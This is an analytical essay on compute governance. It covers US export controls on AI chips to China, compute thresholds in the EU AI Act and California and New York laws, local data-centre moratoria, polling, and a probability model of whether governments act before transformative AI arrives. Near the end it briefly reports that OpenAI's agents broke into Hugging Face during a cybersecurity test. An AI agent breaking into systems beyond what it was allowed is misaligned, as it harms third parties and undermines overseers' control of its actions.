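Serving many users also takes a lot of hardware. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and does not currently plan to train on them. If each chip counts as half an H100, they would provide about as much computing power as all of Horinger has today. The order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and the site may not begin partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

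### Whether anyone could see the window close

Barnett argues that governments will get no clear warning before they lose control. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a developer trains a model what it will be able to do. But analysts can follow some of the trends, namely the number of chips without a known owner, how far closed models lead downloadable ones, and the compute needed to match last year's benchmark scores.

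The missing number is how much compute a dangerous model needs, and it is uncertain enough to support his claim. The earlier forecaster's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI had a standard deviation of 2.5 powers of ten. If she were equally unsure about dangerous models, her date for when a fixed limit stops working would have a standard deviation of more than five years with threefold yearly gains, or two and a half years with tenfold gains. She could not rule out that a limit of 10^26 was already too high.

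Barnett concludes that governments should act early and says his measures would have relatively minor drawbacks. That seems right for research on monitoring, reports from developers, and talks between the United States and China. It is less clear for his proposals to limit direct sales to small buyers and to require chips that work only while they report their location, because universities and small companies would lose some control over their own machines. But if the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, each year without a location requirement would add 1.6 times as many chips as existed at the start of that year, and officials would later have to find them by other means.

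## What governments have done about compute so far

Governments have mainly used compute policy to keep chips from rivals and to attract chip factories and data centres. A few legislatures have also imposed duties on developers that carry out large training runs. No government appears to have capped the compute a developer may use. Officials have stopped some new data centres, mostly to protect power supplies, water or land.

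### Keeping chips from China

The American controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips just under the limits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.

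The equipment controls depended on allies. The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but China could still buy older lithography machines from ASML and other tools from Japanese companies. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older machines that September, 11 months after the first American rule. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

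In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

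The withdrawal was part of a new rule on remote access. Until then, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

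BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and the data centre can be anywhere in the world. TPP is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

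TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would do about 8×10^24 FLOP in a year, less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But BIS adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones, so a company might stay within the limit at each of several unconnected operators and still assemble a much larger total.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports its purchases every month. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will presume that a supplier knew of a forbidden use if a data centre it supplies refuses to identify its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules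 For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill has passed the House but has not become law.

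Three other bills are closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put all three into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

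The bills were not yet law at that point, and a similar one, the Gain AI Act, had failed at the same stage a year earlier. It would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove it from the 2025 defence bill. The Overwatch Act may restrain a president less than its 30-day review suggests. Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of a sale would usually need two thirds of both chambers.

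### The reversals on chip sales to China

The United States changed direction on chip exports four times between April 2025 and November 2026. It first blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. In July it allowed them again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a split in Washington between security officials, who wanted to hold China back, and technology companies, which wanted to sell.

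China then declined the offer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials took offence and told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

The second reversal began in September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. In early October, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The two governments agreed on a truce, and about six weeks after issuing the new rule, BIS (2025) suspended it for a year. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

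In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated speed. BIS put this into effect five weeks later with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse such exports, but under the new rule it judges each application separately. The change covers chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

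The exporter also has to show that the sale will not delay any American order. For any given chip, it may send China no more than half the number it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The government collects a 25% duty when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

The new policy applied only to buyers inside China. BIS would still, by default, refuse a Chinese company H200s for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. But until the remote-access rule took effect, that company could rent faster chips in Malaysia from someone else. These rules are unlikely to have come from one consistent plan for limiting China's compute.

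Sales took most of a year to begin. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s but had earned no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Beijing had advised against purchases, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. It also worried that someone might tamper with the chips in the United States, which they had to pass through so that Washington could collect its duty on them.

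Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending China's permission to import them. Each has the same rated speed as an H100, so together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason.

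The remote-access rule had come out the day before, after Republican losses in the midterm elections and Huang's resignation over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for sending chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang returned 11 days after resigning, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The administration was divided. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over chip exports earlier that month.

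The supply chain changed very little, and American officials could have refused licences throughout. If their ability to do so had determined the policy, the policy should have stayed much the same. The policy changed along with who influenced the president, what China threatened to withhold and how much money the sales would bring.

Supporters of the sales used evidence about compute. Chinese companies had stepped up work on their own chips since 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials came to think sales of older American chips could slow that effort. But people who wanted tighter controls could cite the same companies' low output as a reason not to allow the sales. Phenomenal World argues more broadly against the controls, citing DeepSeek's success in early 2025: either DeepSeek managed with permitted chips and the ban did not stop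 it, or it had banned chips and the ban failed to keep them out. This shows that controls did not prevent one good model, but it is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies would have had without them.

The reversals did not extend to the fastest chips, which both the Biden and Trump administrations withheld from China. Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips there, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The arguments were about older or deliberately weakened chips. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the ban on the best chips fairly well from the supply chain and the US-China rivalry, but would have needed to follow Washington politics to predict what happened to the H20 and H200.

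### Duties for large training runs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission could not impose fines until a year later, so it has had little time to test the rules. Its power to order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market is the closest any of these laws comes to restraint.

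Negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, 20 months before the duties began, and training runs kept growing in the meantime. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for updating it automatically.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and about clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the number format. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just as developers were beginning to reach the training threshold. Grok 3, the first model known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later. The order also covered planned runs, so its reporting requirements could have applied to xAI while Grok 3 was still in training.

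States have since used the same figure in their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 in Illinois also uses a compute threshold.

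In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mainly required developers to publish and report information. This suggests that lawmakers and governors will accept a compute threshold more readily when crossing it creates paperwork than when it could stop a release. A federal law is still only a proposal. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published a revised draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

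### Subsidies, public stakes and permits

Governments have been much more generous in helping companies expand chip production. The American CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion and a tax credit for chip factories. In 2024, China started a third state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The EU and Japan have also subsidised new chip factories. These programmes mostly aim to secure supply and support domestic industry, and much of the money goes to chips for cars, phones and other products.

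The American programme continued under a new president, but on different terms. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants not yet paid and other funding for Intel into a stake of about 10%. The government took no seat on the board, so it gained a share in the company's profits but little control. It also bought a stake in the operator of the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, but neither investment gave it control of an AI laboratory.

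Help with land and permits followed the same course. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, on conditions that included clean power. Trump revoked that order in July and replaced it with his own, which offered faster permits to projects that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. The Energy Department also chose four of its sites for data centres. Developers with long-term plans could count on federal support under either president, but not on the terms staying the same. Other authorities still decide local zoning and grid connections.

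### Limits on data centres

Local and national authorities have stopped data centre construction in several places. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. The Netherlands stopped issuing permits for very large sites for nine months in 2022, then restricted them to a few locations. Ireland's grid operator effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centres from 2022. Ireland later replaced that policy with rules requiring new sites to provide their own power generation or storage.

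American limits have mostly been local. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply their drinking water. In June 2025 Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency, and in August 2026 the state paused grid approvals. Such a pause delays new connections, but data centres that already have power can still train models.

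Opponents of data centres usually cite electricity prices, water and land rather than the dangers of AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, so the result does not show how many of those voters want limits on training.

Local bans have probably had little effect on the world's total compute so far. As long as memory is scarcer than power, a developer that cannot build in one county can install its chips in another. Bans would matter more if many states adopted them at once, or if power became scarcer than memory. Even then, they would restrict sites that serve search results as much as sites that train the strongest models.

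### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023. When American officials raised the risk of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals.

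In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other.

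Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

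These results concern how armies use AI and how governments talk in an emergency. Neither side has publicly agreed to limit its chips or training runs, or to let the other inspect them. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the talks have continued despite new American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the remote-access rule broke the truce, then extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States.

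### How long measures took and how long they lasted

The table compares the main measures. For laws, the time runs from the first proposal, and for agency rules from their release.

| Measure | Time until it applied | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First US chip controls, 2022 | Two weeks or less | In force, since tightened and partly loosened |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Four months planned | Never enforced, withdrawn |
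| US block on H20 sales, 2025 | At once | Lifted after three months |
| US rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, 2025 | At once | Suspended after six weeks |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Three days | In force |
| Chip Security Act | 19 months so far | Not yet law |
| US order on AI, 2023 | Three months | Revoked after 15 months |
| EU duties above 10^25 FLOP | 52 months | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 12 months | In force |
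| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | Applies from January 2027 |
| US chip subsidies | 26 months | Continuing on changed terms |

The US government can impose export controls quickly because the law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue them without prior notice or public comment, and BIS can withdraw them just as quickly. The three new restrictions it imposed between January and September 2025 all ended or were suspended within about four months. Congress took over two years to fund chip factories. Repealing that would have required another act of Congress, and the Trump administration changed the terms of the funding instead.

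How fast a government acts is therefore a poor guide to how long a measure will last. A company that received its H200s in October 2026 keeps them whatever Washington does next. A company that postponed an order in 2025 because of the H20 ban may have lost only a few months. If Congress passes the three chip bills with the defence bill, a president will have less freedom to reverse policy than Trump had in 2025.

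## Does evidence about compute make government action more likely?

A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power is much easier to notice than a better training method, and people who notice it may press their governments to act. But a government may also want the investment, or fear that slowing AI development would let China pull ahead. Growth in compute therefore gives officials reasons both to act and to hold back, and these reasons favour different kinds of action.

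### Data centres as a target for voters

In July 2026 four Democratic legislators in New Mexico proposed a pause on new large data centres, and colleagues told them the idea was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order such a pause on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One legislator was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site that will serve Oracle and OpenAI, but now supports a moratorium after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water.

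On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the results. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a panel that Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Ohio had more of these measures than any other state, and people there worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

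State legislatures had begun to shift away from data-centre incentives before the election. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the share of data-centre bills offering new or larger incentives fell from 32% in the previous few years to 11% in the 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental group, but a few debatable classifications could not explain so large a drop.

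This pressure favours limits on building data centres, which are different from limits on training. Many of the new local limits apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. That is enough power for roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, they could reach the 10^26 FLOP training threshold in California's law in about five and a half months, though no leading laboratory would choose so small a site.

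Developers can also address many of the complaints without cutting back on training. Days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full electricity and infrastructure costs of its facilities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Future of data centers in question*. That may satisfy voters who mainly want lower bills.

Other voters object to AI itself, and data centres are one of the few parts of it that they can see. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin quote the head of an AI safety group who thinks the buildings represent people's fear of losing their jobs. A bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026 would pause the construction of data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI, which would put pressure on Congress to pass them.

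Support for a national data-centre moratorium grew quickly. On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House committee preparing data-centre legislation was not considering one. In the week after the election, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Leading House Democrats did the same a few days later, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But calling for a moratorium is much easier for a politician than enacting one, and Trump could veto any such bill until January 2029.

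### Few companies and many permits

Training frontier models takes so much compute that only a few companies can do it. This makes oversight easier, because an agency can get to know five or ten developers well. Having so few developers has less effect on whether legislators want oversight. A handful of rich companies can also organise against a law more easily than thousands of small ones.

Large sites also need land permits and grid connections, and their owners often ask for tax relief. State and local officials can attach conditions to all of these without passing any law about AI. They can equally use the same powers to speed a project up, so this route can lead to support, oversight or restraint. So far, most of the conditions concern electricity. In Washington State, one legislator wanted data centres to switch to backup generators when the grid runs short. Her bill failed at the last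 moment, and she blames pressure from the industry, according to Ford, in *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?*

Announced limits can also be weaker than they sound. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2026 that Texas would stop issuing new data-centre permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some.

Intelligence services can also see large computing sites. An official who learns that a rival is building a gigawatt cluster may want to support building one to match it, or deny the rival chips. If both sides can see each other's sites, they also have a better basis for a treaty. The evidence therefore makes some kind of government action more likely, but it doesn't show whether that action would speed AI up or slow it down.

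### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI. He thought the laboratories were more likely to work with the government and the cloud companies, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Defense Department, than to be seized outright.

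His compute forecast has done very well. He expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents, use about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and now has nearly 1.5 million.

The political forecast still has up to two years to run, and the evidence for it is mixed. The White House now speaks of "super intelligence", and Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing, roughly as he expected. But what the government has done for AI developers so far, such as speeding up permits, is support rather than a joint project. The Trump administration has held that AI companies should regulate themselves, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*

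One reason to expect a partnership with government was that the investment needed might become too large for private companies. That has not happened yet. The large cloud companies' expected investment in 2026 is about 20 times the federal grants for chip factories. A government might still rescue companies if lenders withdrew and left sites half-built, but a rescue would not necessarily give it control over what those companies train.

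Aschenbrenner's main argument was about security. He thought that a start-up could not protect superhuman AI from Chinese spies and that no government would leave such a weapon in private hands. The size of Colossus 2 is hardly evidence for either claim. His correct predictions about clusters show that he understood the trend in investment, but a forecaster should trust his predictions about the US government only slightly more because of them.

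### Growth, share prices and campaign money

Economic dependence on the AI build-out also makes governments more likely to support it and less likely to restrain it. AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total, according to a St. Louis Fed estimate cited by Epoch AI. The net effect on the economy was smaller because much of that money bought imported chips, but a president who halted construction would still risk a visible slowdown. Barnett adds that large investments now assume continued progress in AI, so any later restraint would do more immediate economic harm.

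Two days after the midterm elections, investors showed how much they feared limits. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, its largest daily drop in 19 months, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Falling share prices do not reliably silence critics, since Hawley and the House Democrats called for a moratorium within two weeks of the crash.

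Limits on building do not hurt every technology company. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to mostly go ahead, and National Law Review notes that approved sites become more valuable when new ones are harder to build. A company with several gigawatts under construction might accept a moratorium that held back its rivals.

The companies also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025. But groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms and pro-industry groups $27.9 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which retells a Politico investigation. Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to the pro-regulation side. Alex Bores, that side's leading candidate in New York, lost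 his primary despite having $19 million of support to the other side's $8 million.

Lobbyists have had more success with particular bills, as in Washington State, than with public opinion. They have also overreached, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Corporate influence makes a strict federal law less likely, but it has not prevented state laws that require reports and safety plans.

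### Rivalry with China

Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. That fear is a reason to support American companies and deny chips to Chinese ones. It is also a reason against slowing down unless both countries agree to do so.

Facts about compute can strengthen or weaken the argument for a pause in AI development. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it could slow down for some months without losing its lead in hardware. Officials who oppose a pause can reply that better algorithms would let China narrow the gap, and that nobody knows by how much.

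A longer halt would need China's agreement. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both countries had lived with nuclear weapons for decades by then, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

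Some critics think chip policy matters little in the long run, because a rival that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. They compare chips with oil, where control of supply mattered in one war but much less after other producers entered the market. Over a decade or more, China could keep spending heavily on its own factories after private investors would have stopped. The industry association SEMI projected that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

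However, China's spending has not given it the chipmaking machines that are hardest to build. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known maker of lithography machines, still had almost no market share in 2025, 23 years after it was founded. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, Chinese factories need more steps to make each chip and produce fewer working ones. China may lack EUV machines well into the 2030s, so export controls could matter for much longer than the critics think.

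How much these controls matter depends on when transformative AI arrives. A ban on finished chips can affect a rival's models within one or two years, while a ban on chipmaking machines takes about five years to have much effect. If transformative AI is three years away, new controls on machines come too late, and if it is 25 years away, China may have replaced both the chips and the machines. Controls on machines are most useful if it arrives between those dates. A government that expects its advantage to fade also has a reason to negotiate while it is still ahead.

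### What polls and predictions show

The clearest poll on the pace of AI is from AP-NORC, a research centre that interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held this view, as did 54% of Republicans. The table lists what several polls asked and gives figures from Labow, Mills, NDTV, and Nazzaro and Frazin.

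| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important a priority should keeping AI under human control be for the government? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Have technology companies done enough to prevent harm to society? | 73% no |
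| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76% yes |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

The last poll, by the Republican firm Cygnal, and NBC's can both be right because they measured different things. Cygnal reported AI's share among competing reasons for a vote, while NBC asked how much this one subject mattered. Someone who chose a candidate because of grocery prices could still call data centres a major factor. Few voters will choose a candidate because of AI alone, but many will approve of limits, and politicians have little to gain by opposing them.

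The public also cares less about competing with China than Trump does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults rated it a highly important aim of AI policy. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do better, so it is unclear who would gain from acting.

None of these answers measures support for a cap on training runs, a treaty or a government takeover. A person who wants AI under human control may favour safety tests but reject a halt, and someone who opposes a data centre nearby may accept one in another state. Polls like these are decent evidence that the public supports oversight, weaker evidence that it supports restraint, and almost no evidence that it supports a takeover.

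Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, said in November that he was "confident" the legislature would pass legislation on data centres in 2027. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that new limits were unlikely to slow frontier AI soon, because sites already under construction would keep progress on track through 2028. He saw more risk to projects planned for later years. His view fits the evidence from Ohio and implies that a moratorium passed in 2027 might have little effect on AI that arrives in 2029.

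Stock prices can also provide a forecast of government action. If investors thought a firm national limit on data centres would cut the Nasdaq by 40%, its 5.5% fall in November would match a rise of about 14 percentage points in the chance they gave such a limit. The 40% is an assumption, and so is treating fear of a limit as the only cause of the fall. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* linked the fall to fears for data-centre construction, but investors were also reacting to a new Congress and a war with Iran.

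### Whether action comes before the AI

A forecaster can combine her two estimates if she treats government action as something that may happen in any year. Let h be the yearly chance of binding action, meaning a legal duty or limit that developers cannot ignore, and T the number of years until transformative AI arrives. If h stays constant, then

chance that action comes first = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Assuming an illustrative 10% chance of government action each year, the chance of action before advanced AI arrives is 27% if AI is three years away and 65% if it is ten. But a forecaster might also think that very large computing sites, and the powerful models trained at them, would alarm governments. If that raised the yearly chance to 25%, the chance of action within three years would be 58%.

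The action also has to work. Better algorithms, hidden chips and downloadable models all gradually weaken government control, so she gives action a higher chance of working in the three-year case.

| Yearly chance | Years until arrival | Action comes first | It still works | Timely and effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27% | 80% | 22% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 3 | 58% | 80% | 46% |

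Short timelines therefore lower the chance of timely action unless urgency raises the yearly rate enough to compensate. In this example, the rate would have to reach 30% over three years for action to be as likely to come first as it is at 10% over ten years. Because early action is more likely to work, a rate of only 16% is enough to equalize the chances that action both comes first and works.

The same arithmetic shows how hardware news changes both estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in ten, and then a record order for chips raises her probability of three years to 70%. If governments act at a rate of 10% a year in either case, the chance that they act before advanced AI arrives falls from 46% to 39%. If urgency raises the rate to 25% a year in the three-year case, that chance barely changes, from 61% to 60%. In this example,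 how governments respond to urgency matters more than the exact arrival date.

Delays in lawmaking matter most when advanced AI arrives soon. If a law takes effect two years after legislators commit to it, only commitments made in the first year can help in the three-year case. If the chance of a commitment is 10% a year, the delay cuts the chance that the law is in force before advanced AI arrives from 27% to 10% in the three-year case, but only from 65% to 57% in the ten-year case. Export controls can take effect within days, so short timelines favour measures that a president can impose alone. Denial is the obvious example, and a takeover under emergency powers might be another. Statutory oversight and treaties that need inspectors are more plausible on longer timelines.

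The yearly rate will not stay constant. Trump's veto makes a federal law restraining American developers less likely while he is president. A forecaster who expects transformative AI before 2029 should probably use a low rate for restraint in the United States, unless she expects something to change his mind or turn many Republicans against him. One who expects it in 2036 has at least two more presidential elections to consider.

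### Incidents and compute as triggers

States have turned against data centres more because of computing infrastructure people can see than because of any accident with AI. Most state legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill in June. The year's most prominent AI incident came later, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test.

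Alarm over how well Claude Mythos could break into computer systems led to talks with China. Officials had known for years that training compute was growing, but that had not led to talks. Mythos's hacking ability was shown in a demonstration rather than an accident, but it made an abstract danger concrete, as accidents often do.

By November the two causes had combined. ynet lists the Hugging Face break-in and the widely shared resignation of an Anthropic researcher among the events that alarmed the public before the election. It also reports that campaigners translated the fear of extinction into everyday concerns such as jobs, children's safety and, above all, data centres. Democratic campaigns ran 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres, up from none between 2020 and 2024. Incidents may have convinced some voters that AI was dangerous, but a data centre near their homes gave them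 something specific to vote against.

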